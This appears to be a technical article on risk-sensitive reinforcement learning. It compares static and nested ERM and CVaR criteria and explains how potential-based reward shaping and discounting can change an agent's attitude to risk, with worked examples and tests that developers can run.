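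An equivalent formula for ERM shows where the difference comes from:

ERM(X; β) = minimum over distributions Q of E_Q[X] + KL(Q, P)/β.

Here P is the true distribution, E_Q is the mean under Q, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P. One can imagine an opponent who changes the probabilities to hurt the agent and incurs a penalty for each change. Under the static criterion, the penalty for a given change is the same at step 100 as at step 0, but discounting shrinks the harm it does, so the opponent barely distorts late gambles. Under the nested criterion, the penalty is discounted too, so the opponent distorts late gambles as much as early ones.

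A nested agent therefore makes the same choices if its clock restarts. Nobody can exploit it by selling it a late gamble and buying the gamble back after a restart, as they could with the static ERM agent.

### When the result becomes known

Suppose the agent learns the result of a gamble X at step k and receives the payment at the same step. The nested criterion values it at ERM(X; β) on that date, and nothing else is uncertain before then, so its value at step 0 is

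γᵏ ERM(X; β) = ERM(γᵏX; β/γᵏ).

A payment X at step k has a present value of γᵏX. If the agent learns the result only at step k, it judges this present value as if its risk coefficient were β/γᵏ, which increases with k. If it learns the result at step 0 and the payment still comes at step k, the value is ERM(γᵏX; β), with the original coefficient.

Suppose an agent with β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9 has an even chance of receiving 0 or 10 at step 10. Measured in step-10 reward, the gamble is worth 3.05 if the agent learns the result at step 0, 2.18 if it learns it at step 5 and 1.37 if it learns it at step 10. The agent would give up 1.68 of reward at step 10 to learn the result ten steps earlier, although it cannot act on the information. A static ERM agent values the gamble at 3.05 in all three cases.

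David Kreps and Porteus developed a general theory of such preferences in 1978. In their theory, a person's attitude to early news depends on the curvature of the function that links present utility to future utility. For the exponential recursion, let Z be exp(−βV), where V is the value at the next step once the result is known. Lower values of Z are better. If the news comes at the next step, the agent averages Z and then raises the average to the power γ. If the news comes now, it raises Z to the power γ and then averages. Since the power γ is a concave function, Jensen's inequality gives

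E[Z^γ] ≤ (E[Z])^γ,

so early news is at least as good. Without discounting, the two sides are equal and the agent has no preference.

Deferring a reward is therefore harmless if the designer compensates for the delay and the state records the deferred reward as soon as the agent earns it. If the agent also learns the outcome later, a nested ERM agent values the gamble less, even though every run has the same return. An extra sensor that reveals results earlier makes the agent value the gamble more, even though the rewards are unchanged.

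Nested CVaR is positively homogeneous, so the value of a single gamble doesn't depend on when the agent learns the result. It can depend on whether the agent learns the result all at once or in parts. Suppose two fair coin tosses each pay 0 or 10, and α = 0.5. If the agent sees only the total, the CVaR is 5, because the worst half of outcomes consists equally of totals of 0 and 10. If the agent sees one toss after the other, the nested CVaR is 0.

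### A 1% risk of disaster

Thoppe and colleagues illustrate Porteus's recursion with a process that has a good state and a bad one. The bad state gives a reward of −10 at every step forever, so with γ = 0.9 its value is −100. In the good state, a safe action gives no reward and keeps the process there, while a risky action gives a reward of 1 but leads to the bad state with probability 0.01.

An agent that maximises expected return takes the risk, because always doing so is worth 1 + 0.9 × (0.99 × 0.917 − 0.01 × 100) = 0.917. With θ = 0.1, the recursion gives the safe action a value of 0 and the risky one a value of

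1 − 9 log(0.99 + 0.01e¹⁰) = −47.6.

The nested agent has the same preference at every step, so it never takes the risk. It would take it only if θ were below about 0.0021.

The corresponding static agent starts with β = 0.1/0.9 = 0.111. If it takes the risk once at step t and acts safely afterwards, the value in the units of that step is

1 − (9/0.9ᵗ) log[0.99 + 0.01 exp(10 × 0.9ᵗ)].

| Step | Static value of one risk | Nested value of one risk |
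|---|---|---|
| 0 | −47.6 | −47.6 |
| 10 | −6.10 | −47.6 |
| 20 | −0.74 | −47.6 |
| 30 | −0.12 | −47.6 |
| 37 | 0.003 | −47.6 |
| 40 | 0.03 | −47.6 |

On this calculation, the static agent would start taking the risk at step 37. But an agent that falls into the bad state also loses the chance to take favourable risks later. At step 38, that chance is worth 0.48, which is enough to make the safe action better at step 37, where the two actions were very close. The optimal static policy therefore starts taking the risk at step 38.

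The true probability that the risky action leads to the bad state is 0.01. The nested agent acts as if the imaginary opponent had raised it to 0.996, while the static agent at step 38 acts as if it were 0.012.

From step 38, the static agent takes the risk at every step, so it is certain to reach the bad state eventually, after 100 risky steps on average. Because of discounting, this plan's ERM at step 0 is only 0.009 higher than that of always acting safely, although the two plans lead to completely different long-run outcomes.

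### A disputed equivalence

Thoppe and colleagues state in a theorem that, for stationary policies, the solution of Porteus's recursion equals the expected exponential utility of the discounted return. They conclude that the policy they derive from the recursion is optimal for this static criterion among stationary policies. Naskar and colleagues treat the recursion as optimising a different criterion, and Jensen's inequality shows that they are right.

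For a fixed policy, let X be the expected value of exp(−βG) from a given state and action, and let x be the corresponding solution of the recursion. Lower values are better for both. In the proof, Thoppe and colleagues correctly use the inequality for early and late news to show that X is at most x. To show that x is also at most X, they would have to move a power inside an average repeatedly, but Jensen's inequality gives the opposite of the inequality this step needs.

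Their own example shows the gap. For the policy that always takes the risk, a run that falls after k risky steps has a return of 10 − 110 × 0.9ᵏ, and the probability of this is 0.01 × 0.99ᵏ⁻¹. Summing over k gives X = 305. The recursion for the same policy is

x = exp(−0.111)[0.99x⁰·⁹ + 0.01e¹⁰],

and its solution is 385. In units of reward, the static value is −51.5 and the nested value is −53.6. Both criteria prefer always acting safely, which has a value of 0, so the example does not reveal any disagreement about which policy is better.

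The ranking of policies can change if a choice arises only late in the episode. Suppose the agent walks along a corridor for 30 steps and then chooses between a sure 4 and an even chance of 0 or 10, with β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. Taking the sure 4 and gambling are both stationary policies, because the choice depends only on the state. At the end of the corridor, the gamble is worth 4.74 under the static criterion and 1.37 under the nested one. The agent therefore takes the sure 4 under the nested criterion, although gambling has the higher expected exponential utility.

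If the episode begins at the end of the corridor instead, the sure 4 is the better choice under static ERM too. This means no stationary policy is optimal from every starting state under the static criterion, so a recursion that produces a single stationary policy cannot solve the static problem in general.

The two values are close if the episode is short and γ is near 1. At step t, the static coefficient is βγᵗ and the nested one is β. If the remaining return always lies in a range of width D, its variance is at most D²/4 under any reweighting of the probabilities, and raising the coefficient from βγᵗ to β lowers the ERM by at most β(1 − γᵗ)D²/8. Since 1 − γᵗ is at most t(1 − γ), adding up these differences over an episode of n steps bounds the gap by

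(1 − γ)βD²n(n − 1)/16.

With a ten-step corridor and γ = 0.999, for example, the gamble is worth 1.39 under the static criterion and 1.37 under the nested one. At γ = 1, the two values are equal because of the tower property.

Thoppe and colleagues' proofs that their two learning algorithms converge to the solution of the recursion still hold despite the error. But that solution has to be interpreted differently, because the policy the agent learns is optimal for the nested criterion.

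Learning this policy from experience is harder than ordinary Q-learning because the recursion takes the logarithm of an average. The logarithm of a single sample is a biased estimate of that quantity. One of their algorithms therefore keeps a running estimate of the average, which it updates quickly, and adjusts the action values more slowly. The other learns x directly. From a single transition, it computes

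exp(−βr) × [minimum over a' of x(s', a')]^γ

and moves x(s, a) towards the result. The average is now the outermost operation, so one sample is enough for an unbiased estimate.

Shaping is compatible with both algorithms if the sampled shaping term is included in the reward in the exponent. For the second algorithm, shaping multiplies the correct value of x in state s by exp(βΦ(s)). The factor from the next state, exp(βγΦ(s')), cancels against the shaping reward, so each sample equals the original times exp(βΦ(s)). If the agent also multiplies its initial estimates for each state s by exp(βΦ(s)), it makes the same choices throughout training as it would without shaping, given the same experience.

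### Dividing an episode into more steps

Suppose an agent independently receives 1 or −1 with equal probability at each of 100 steps, without discounting. At α = 0.5, the CVaR of each step's reward is −1. The nested CVaR is the sum of these values, −100. The agent gets this total only if it loses at every step, which has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. The static CVaR of the total reward is −7.96, because gains and losses mostly offset each other.

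Throughout the table, the total has a variance of 100, while the number of tosses in the episode changes. The last column uses β = 0.1 and applies to both static and nested ERM, which are equal without discounting.

| Number of tosses | Gain or loss per toss | Nested CVaR | Static CVaR | ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −10 | −10 | −4.34 |
| 4 | 5 | −20 | −7.5 | −4.80 |
| 25 | 2 | −50 | −8.06 | −4.97 |
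| 100 | 1 | −100 | −7.96 | −4.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | −1,000 | −7.98 | −5.00 |

When agents can pay 15 to avoid the tosses, the nested CVaR agent accepts a single toss but pays to avoid four or more. The static CVaR and ERM agents accept the tosses in every row.

Bäuerle and Glauner connect nested criteria with robust decision processes, in which an opponent chooses the probabilities within set limits. For CVaR at level α, the opponent can multiply the probability of an outcome by up to 1/α. The static criterion applies this limit once to each complete run, so at α = 0.5 no run can become more than twice as likely. The nested criterion applies it at every step, so in a 100-step run the opponent can double the probability of a loss at each step, which can make the worst run certain.

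A designer who makes an agent act more often must therefore change α to keep its caution similar. For fair tosses of size h and α of at least 0.5, the CVaR of each toss is −h(1 − α)/α. To get a nested value of about −8, the designer needs α = 0.926 for 100 tosses of size 1 and α = 0.992 for 10,000 tosses of size 0.1. These levels may not produce the same caution in another problem.

Nested CVaR can still be the right objective if the agent needs to stay within a safety margin at every step. If only the final total matters, the extra caution in the lower rows of the table comes from how the designer divided time into steps.

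### Agents that optimise neither criterion

Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole distribution of the remaining return for each action, instead of only its mean. A common way to make a distributional agent cautious is to have it choose the action whose return distribution has the highest CVaR in each state. The agent then assesses risk at every step, as under the nested criterion, but it applies CVaR to the whole remaining return, as under the static criterion.

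The following undiscounted game, with α = 0.5, shows how the rule can fail. The agent can take a sure reward of 3.5 or play. If it plays, it first receives 0 or 10 from a coin toss, then chooses between a mild gamble that gives 3 or 5 and a wild one that gives 0 or 12. The two outcomes of the toss and of each gamble are equally likely.

After the toss, the mild gamble has a CVaR of 3 and the wild one 0, so the distributional agent plans to take the mild one. The agent's total from playing is 3, 5, 13 or 15 with equal probability, which has a CVaR of 4, so it plays because 4 is more than 3.5.

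| Policy | Static CVaR | Nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Take the sure 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Play, then always take the mild gamble | 4 | 3 |
| Play, take the wild gamble after 0 and the mild one after 10 | 6 | 0 |

The distributional agent follows the policy in the second row, which is optimal in neither column. A nested agent would not play, because it looks at the worse result of the toss and then at the worse result of the mild gamble. A static agent would play but take the wild gamble after a 0, as in the earlier coin game.

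Lim and Malik (2022), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, showed that the rule can miss both optima in this way, and proposed a modified update to correct it. The rule does not always miss both. In the game above, for example, the distributional agent would be optimal under the nested criterion if the sure amount were 2 instead of 3.5. Later papers sometimes describe the result as if the rule always missed both, but *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) states more carefully that such a rule does not necessarily optimise either criterion.

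If the agent uses ERM instead of CVaR and does not discount, the static and nested criteria no longer conflict. By the tower property, the action whose remaining return has the highest ERM is then best under both.

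## How can shaping and discounting be used without changing the agent's attitude to risk?

A developer can shape rewards without changing the agent's attitude to risk by making the shaped return equal the original return in every run, or by adding the shaping to a version of the problem in which the agent maximises an expected value. Discounting has no similar correction, so the developer has to choose the discount factor and the risk coefficient together, or model the end of the episode explicitly.

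### Paying back the starting potential

Shaping adds γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) to the return of an n-step run. If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, and the developer adds Φ(s₀) to the first reward, nothing is left over:

G' = G + γⁿ × 0 − Φ(s₀) + Φ(s₀) = G.

If the depot has a potential of 5, the delivery robot's first reward on the road rises from 4 to 9 and its second stays at 0. The road therefore returns 9 again, and the ford again returns 18 or 0.

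Every static criterion then ranks policies as it did before shaping. This includes square-root utility and the probability of beating a target, whose rankings ordinary shaping can change. Fixed limits on risk also need no adjustment. The extra reward is the same for every action in the start state, so it doesn't affect the agent's comparison of those actions. Shaping can still change how an agent ranks policies if it measures risk on single rewards.

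If the agent can return to its start state later in the episode, the state must record whether the episode has just begun. A separate initial state with a potential of zero, as in RUDDER, meets this requirement.

Skalse and colleagues also prove the converse: if the returns from two reward functions always differ by the same constant, the rewards differ by potential-based shaping. The constant is zero only if the potential is zero at every start state, so shaping with such a potential is essentially the only way to preserve returns exactly. They also prove that if one set of returns is always c times the other, the rewards differ by that factor as well as by this kind of shaping. If c is positive, CVaR still ranks policies in the same order, but an agent using ERM needs its risk coefficient divided by c to keep the same ranking.

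An average starting potential of zero is enough for expected return, but not for CVaR. In *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026) learn a potential and remove the constant that it adds to expected returns. In theory they do this by adding a common start state with a potential of zero, and in practice by adding a term to the training loss. A loss term that controlled only the average starting potential would not be enough for CVaR.

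In the earlier example, the agent starts in A or B with equal probability. In A it chooses between a sure 5 and an even chance of 0 or 12, and in B it receives 20. Shaping with potentials of −8.5 in A and 8.5 in B, which average zero, gives a CVaR at α = 0.5 of 11.5 for the sure amount and 10 for the gamble. The agent therefore takes the sure amount, although it would gamble under the original rewards.

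When a run stops at a time limit that isn't part of the task, many programs add an estimate of the reward the agent would have earned afterwards. The last state should then keep its potential. An estimate learned from shaped rewards is already lower by that potential, so setting the potential to zero would subtract it twice.

### Replacing a random potential with a single number

Since fresh draws from a random potential may not cancel, Gimelfarb and colleagues propose replacing the random potential Φ(s) with its value under the agent's own risk measure U:

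φ(s) = U(Φ(s)).

This is a fixed number for each state s, so under a translation-invariant risk measure it lowers the value of every action in s equally, as an ordinary potential does.

In the earlier choice of routes, the hill returned 10 and had a potential of 5 or −5, while the valley returned 9. At α = 0.5, the CVaR of the hill's potential is −5. Using this value as the potential gives the agent a shaping reward of −5 on entering the hill and +5 on leaving. These cancel, so the hill still returns 10 and the agent still takes it.

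Any other fixed number would cancel as well, including the average, 0, but the risk measure is used because it speeds up learning. Gimelfarb and colleagues prove that if φ(s) is the highest value of U attainable from s, then after shaping the best action in every state is worth zero and all worse actions are worth less than zero. For an agent with β = 0.5 that chooses between a sure 4 and an even chance of 0 or 10, this potential is 4. After shaping, the sure amount is worth 0 and the gamble is worth −2.63.

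This helps less than the ideal potential does under expected return, where the agent can find the best action from the average immediate reward alone. In the earlier undiscounted game for a distributional agent, with α = 0.5, playing had a CVaR of 4, against 3.5 for the sure option. The coin toss pays 0 or 10, and the ideal potential is 4 at the start and 3 after the toss. The immediate shaped reward is therefore −0.5 for the sure option and either −1 or 9 for playing. The CVaR of these immediate rewards is higher for the sure option (−0.5) than for playing (−1), although playing is the better choice under the agent's own rule, so the agent still has to learn the distribution of the whole remaining return.

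The replacement also discards whatever the expert knew about the spread of outcomes, except for the spread's effect on one number. Gimelfarb and colleagues report no experiments, so it is unclear how much this slows learning.

### Keeping random rewards in the state

For software that accepts only one reward for each state and action, *State-Augmentation Transformations for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2018) recommends adding information to the state instead of averaging random rewards. The simplified process then keeps the whole distribution of returns, not only its mean.

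In the ford example, the model can give zero reward for the crossing itself and record the result in the next state. One step later, the robot receives 20 if it reached the far bank and nothing if it landed in the mud. With γ = 0.9, the returns are 18 and 0, as before. This change adds states to the model, and the developer has to adjust the reward for the extra step of delay.

### A CVaR problem that maximises an expectation

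The shaping theorems for expected return can also apply to CVaR if the state includes Bäuerle and Ott's number z, which tracks how far the agent is ahead of or behind its target. This is because, for a given starting z, the agent maximises the expected value of −(G + z)₋, where G is the return and x₋ is the amount by which x falls below zero, so that (−3)₋ = 3 and 3₋ = 0.

The agent receives the penalty for its shortfall only when the episode ends, so it never receives one in a process that never ends. Muni and colleagues prove that the only bounded solution of the resulting equation assigns a value of zero to every state and every z. A program that starts with all values at zero, as many do, would never change them and would rate all actions equally. The correct solution is unbounded, because the shortfall grows without limit as z falls, and a program finds it only if its initial values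 already have a particular shape.

Muni and colleagues instead give the agent a reward at every step for reducing its shortfall:

r̃ = z₋ − (r + z)₋.

Their example has γ = 0.5 and starts with z = 0.

| Step | Original reward | z before | z after | Bäuerle–Ott reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −3 | 2 | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | −2 | −4 | 0 | 0 |

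All later rewards are zero. The original return is 1 − 1.5 + 0.25 = −0.25, so the shortfall is 0.25. The new rewards add up to −0.5 + 0.25 = −0.25, the negative of the shortfall, but the agent gets them at the steps where its position changes.

Muni and colleagues prove that the update for the new rewards is a contraction, meaning that applying it to any two sets of bounded values shrinks the largest difference between them to at most γ times its previous size. Repeated updates therefore converge to the same correct solution from any bounded starting values. At γ = 0.9, the largest error is below 1% of its original size after 44 updates.

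For α = 0.5, the method finds the best CVaR policy in the earlier coin game, where a toss gives 0 or 10 and the agent then takes a sure 4 or an even chance of 0 or 12, without discounting. A suitable starting z is −12. After a toss of 0, z is still −12, so the sure option gives a new reward of 4 and the gamble gives 0 or 12, an average of 6. After a toss of 10, z is −2, so the sure option gives a new reward of 2 and the gamble gives 0 or 2, an average of 1. An agent that maximises the expected new reward therefore gambles after a 0 and takes the sure amount after a 10.

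### The new reward is potential-based shaping

The reward that Muni and colleagues propose has the form of potential-based shaping, with the potential Φ(s, z) = −z₋. Since the next value of z is (r + z)/γ,

γΦ(s', z') − Φ(s, z) = −γ[(r + z)/γ]₋ + z₋ = z₋ − (r + z)₋.

Muni and colleagues don't make this connection or cite Ng, Harada and Russell. In a lay summary for the ICML conference, Muni and colleagues call the method reward redistribution.

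In episodes that end, the new rewards equal Bäuerle and Ott's final penalty plus shaping terms whose final potential is zero. By the ordinary shaping theorem, the new rewards therefore don't change the best policy for any starting z.

In an endless process, the usual theorem requires a bounded potential, but −z₋ has no lower bound. In the table's example, z doubles at every step after step 3 while γⁿ halves, so γⁿΦ stays at −0.25 forever. This leftover term is minus the shortfall, the objective missing from the endless version, so shaping here supplies that reward rather than only speeding up learning.

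The starting potential matters when the developer chooses z. Let v(z) be the best expected sum of new rewards from the start state. The highest attainable CVaR is the largest value over z of

[v(z) − z₋]/α − z.

The term −z₋ cancels the starting potential, which differs between values of z. In the coin game, v(−12) = 9, so the formula gives (9 − 12)/0.5 + 12 = 6, the CVaR found earlier. Without this term, the formula would favour ever lower values of z.

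A developer can add further potentials to the new rewards, based on the state, on z or on both, without changing the agent's attitude to risk, even if the start state is random. In the example with starts A and B, if the starting z is −12 and a potential of 17 in B is added to the new rewards, the expected new reward in A is still 6 for the gamble and 5 for the sure amount, so the agent gambles, as it should. Adding the same potential to the original rewards reversed the choice. If the extra potential depends on z, the developer must also add back its average over the start states when choosing z.

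Averaging also leaves the agent's attitude to risk unchanged, for the same reason, if the developer averages the new rewards and still updates z with the original ones. After a toss of 10 in the coin game, the gamble's new rewards average 1, while the sure amount's new reward is 2. If the developer instead averaged the gamble's payments to 6 and then calculated the new reward from that average, the result would be 2, and the agent would wrongly rate the options equally.

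### What the method costs in practice

The agent has to track z both during and after training. Because z can take any value in a range, Muni and colleagues round it to a grid. They prove that the resulting loss in CVaR is at most γ/(1 − γ) times the grid spacing, divided by α. Their main experiments use γ = 0.9 and 5,000 grid values from −110 to 110, so the spacing is about 0.044 and the bound is about 0.4/α. The bound is about 0.8 at α = 0.5 but 40 at α = 0.01, which guarantees little when returns lie between −100 and 0. In their tests, the gap between upper and lower estimates shrank as the grid became finer.

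The error bounds also assume that no reward is positive. Muni and colleagues suggest subtracting a constant from every reward if necessary, since shifting all returns equally leaves the best CVaR policy unchanged. This works for an endless process, where subtracting 1 per step at γ = 0.9 lowers every return by 10. But if rewards stop when an episode ends, a 2-step run loses 1.9 and a 10-step run loses 6.5, which favours finishing early. To keep the shift equal, the final state must continue to produce the negative reward.

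They tested the method on a 4 × 5 grid in which a robot travels to a goal past craters. Each step costs 1, or 10 in a crater, and the robot moves as intended with probability 0.75. They computed policies with known transition probabilities and also learned them from 75,000 training episodes. They repeated each procedure ten times and simulated 10,000 runs for each policy.

At low α, both methods achieved a higher CVaR than the risk-neutral policy. More cautious agents took a longer, safer route and entered craters less often. The two methods gave similar results except for α between 0.5 and 0.6, where the best route changes and the learned policies varied more. One training run gives a policy for every α, because the program can recalculate each observed transition for all values of z.

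These experiments show that the method finds sensible cautious policies on a small problem. They don't compare the new rewards with Bäuerle and Ott's sparse ones, so they don't measure how much the shaping speeds up learning. Muni and colleagues say that being restricted to small problems with a table of values is a limitation, and they expect neural networks to handle a continuous z directly.

### Choosing the discount factor and the risk coefficient together

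An agent using static ERM judges a gamble at step t with the coefficient βγᵗ, so a developer who changes γ also has to reconsider β. If β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the coefficient at step 10 is 0.174. After raising γ to 0.99, the developer can keep the same coefficient at step 10 by lowering β to 0.5 × (0.9/0.99)¹⁰ = 0.193.

This matches the agent's caution only at that step. At step 0 the coefficient falls from 0.5 to 0.193, and at step 30 it rises from 0.021 to 0.143. Given a choice between a sure 4 and an even chance of 0 or 10, the agent now starts gambling at step 85 instead of step 18. If the agent should treat a gamble the same way at every step, the developer can use a nested criterion, which keeps the coefficient fixed but makes the timing of information matter.

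Moghimi and colleagues' algorithm lets the developer choose the discount function and the risk measure separately. The discount function can be any that never rises with time, and the risk measure must come from the family of optimized certainty equivalents. The agent's state includes the time step and a running total like z, so the agent can optimise the risk measure of the whole discounted return. The effects of the two choices still interact under criteria that are sensitive to scale, such as ERM.

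If γ accounts only for the chance that the episode ends, the developer can remove the discount and model termination explicitly, as Su and colleagues do. If γ also reflects impatience, the developer can split it into a discount factor and a survival probability. For example, a γ of 0.9 can be split into a discount factor of 0.95 and a survival probability of about 0.947.

The table applies this to the process that costs 0.2 per step.

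| Model | Expected return | CVaR, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor of 0.9, no termination | −2 | −2 |
| Discount factor of 0.95, survival probability of 0.947 | −2 | −3.88 |
| No discounting, survival probability of 0.9 | −2 | −7.68 |

The developer cannot determine which model is right from the expected return. The right model depends on how much of the 0.9 represents a real risk of ending, which the developer has to estimate from data or knowledge of the task.

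### Can an ordinary reward express risk aversion?

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that developers generally cannot build risk aversion into a reward that depends only on the current state and action. If they could, they could train an ordinary agent to maximise expected return on that reward and would not need any of these precautions.

Their theorem compares two reward functions with the same states, actions and discount factor γ, where γ is at least 0.5. If both rank all infinite sequences of states and actions in the same order of return, one return must be a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. An increasing utility function preserves the order, so a new reward whose return equals the utility of the old return would have to meet this condition. Curved utilities don't meet it, so no new reward can have a return equal to an exponential,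 power, logarithmic or quadratic utility of the old return, except when the rewards are trivial.

Without discounting, under exponential utility with β = 0.2, a payment of 10 raises utility by 0.865 if the agent has earned nothing so far, but only by 0.117 if it has already earned 10. If the payment comes from the same state and action in both cases, an ordinary reward must have the same value in both, so it can't match both increases in utility.

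Skalse and Abate don't know whether the theorem needs γ to be at least 0.5, though γ is at least that high in most applications. A more important assumption is that the theorem's condition must hold for every sequence, including those that cannot happen in the environment. If each state can be reached by only one path, as in a tree, a reward can reproduce any function of the return. Skalse and Abate consider this exception unhelpful because the developer would need detailed knowledge of the environment and the reward would not work in a different one.

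They also require the reward to rank all policies correctly, not just to make the right one optimal. Any single deterministic policy that depends only on the state is optimal under some ordinary reward, but a developer who already knows the desired policy has little need for reinforcement learning.

Adding the accumulated reward to the state avoids the limit. The agent's reward can then be the change in the utility of its running total, as in the earlier square-root example. The payment of 10 changes the utility by 0.865 in one augmented state and by 0.117 in another. With discounting, the state must also include the time step, and the program divides the change at step t by γᵗ.

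The theorem still holds for the augmented process, but it also covers many sequences that can't occur because the recorded total doesn't match the rewards. The augmented reward only has to be right on the possible sequences, so it relies on the same exception as the tree. Skalse and Abate's objection to that exception is much weaker here, because the program can calculate the new reward from the original rewards it observes, without knowing the transition probabilities, and the same formula works in other environments.

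CVaR is harder, because it is not an expected utility of the return. For a given starting z, Muni and colleagues' reward works the same way in any environment, but the best z depends on the transition probabilities. A developer who moves the agent to a new environment has to search for z again.

### Tests that a developer can run

The easiest test is to compare the original and shaped returns of the same recorded runs. The difference should be the same for every run, apart from rounding. The shaped returns should be calculated from the rewards the learning algorithm receives after any clipping or rescaling.

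The table gives the shaped return minus the original return for the delivery robot, using the potentials given earlier. In the third row, the programmer left γ out of the shaping term, although the agent still discounts at 0.9.

| Change | Road | Ford, far bank | Ford, mud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct shaping | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Correct shaping with payback | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shaping term without γ | −4 | −4 | −5 |
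| Crossing payment averaged | 0 | −3.6 | 14.4 |

Comparing average returns would miss the problem in the last row, because the ford's average difference is 0.8 × (−3.6) + 0.2 × 14.4 = 0. If the difference varies only with the start state, the starting potential was probably not added back to the return. If it varies with the final state or the length of the run, the developer should check the potential at the end of the run.

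Small shaping errors may not change which policy the agent prefers. If the difference between the shaped and original returns is always within ε of some constant, CVaR, value-at-risk and ERM each change by that constant, give or take ε. Two policies therefore keep their order if their original scores differ by more than 2ε. With the missing γ, every difference is within 0.5 of −4.5, so the error can't reverse a choice between policies whose original scores are more than 1 apart.

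The sample has to be large enough to include rare runs. If an error affects one run in 100, a sample of 100 runs misses it 37% of the time, and a sample of 300 misses it 5% of the time. For CVaR at a low α, those rare runs may determine the score.

The developer can test whether start states matter by adding a different constant to the returns from each start state and recomputing every policy's score. If this reverses a choice between policies, as lowering returns from B by 17 did in the example with A and B, the developer has to add the starting potentials back to the returns. If it reverses a choice for a language model, the developer must be able to justify the relative scores of different prompts.

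Adding the same constant to every start state should not change the ranking under CVaR or ERM. If it does change an agent's behaviour after retraining, the developer should look for automatic rescaling, a fixed limit on risk, or a starting z that was not adjusted.

Finally, the developer can vary γ while holding the risk setting fixed. Moghimi and colleagues make a similar comparison between γ = 0.8 and hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward at step t the weight 1/(1 + t). They use a grid with six targets, where the more distant targets take longer to reach.

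| Criterion | Target chosen with γ = 0.8 | Target chosen with hyperbolic discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 2 | 1 |
| ERM, β = 0.5 | 3 | 5 |
| ERM, β = 1.5 | 4 | 6 |

The same change in discounting makes the risk-neutral agent choose a nearer target but makes both cautious agents choose a more distant one. A developer who checked only the risk-neutral agent would wrongly expect the cautious agents to choose a nearer target too.

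However, the targets in this grid differ in both timing and risk, so the results mix changes in patience with changes in caution. A cleaner test is to offer the agent a sure amount and a gamble that pay at the same step, and to repeat the choice at different steps. An agent that maximises expected return makes the same choice every time, so if an agent switches, as the static ERM agent does from the sure 4 to the gamble, its caution must have changed.

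### The missing experiments

A short literature search found no published deep-learning experiment that varies the shaping while holding a risk measure of the return fixed, though one may exist. The evidence for these remedies therefore consists mainly of proofs and small examples.

The closest work concerns uncertainty about the reward function. Liu, Summa and their co-authors train an agent to maximise its expected return under the worst reward function in a plausible set. Liu and colleagues keep only one function from each group whose members differ only by shaping. They report higher returns, faster learning and smaller losses when the rewards change than comparison methods across several environments. But their worst case is over reward functions, not the random outcomes of a run, so the results do not show how shaping affects CVaR or ERM.

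Their criterion needs the same precaution about constants. Suppose one policy has expected returns of 5 and 3 under two possible reward functions, and another has 4 under both. The second policy has the better worst case, 4 against 3. If shaping lowers all returns under the first reward function by 10, the first policy has the better worst case, −5 against −6. Setting the constant to zero for every reward function prevents this reversal.

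The missing tests would need careful controls, because shaping can evidently make an agent look more cautious by disrupting its training, even if the objective hasn't changed. *RECREG* (2026), which concerns safety constraints rather than a risk measure of the return, includes an experiment on a small grid. One form of potential-based shaping made a comparison algorithm settle on the safest possible policy, which earned no reward, while another form improved both safety and performance.

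A useful experiment would fix α, start episodes in different states, and train risk-sensitive agents with no shaping, with ordinary shaping, and with shaping that adds the starting potential back. It would compare their returns under the original rewards over many training runs. In theory, adding the starting potential back leaves the optimal policies the same as with no shaping, while ordinary shaping may change them. Risk-neutral agents trained with the same three reward schemes would serve as a control, since any lasting difference between the schemes would have to come from the training process.
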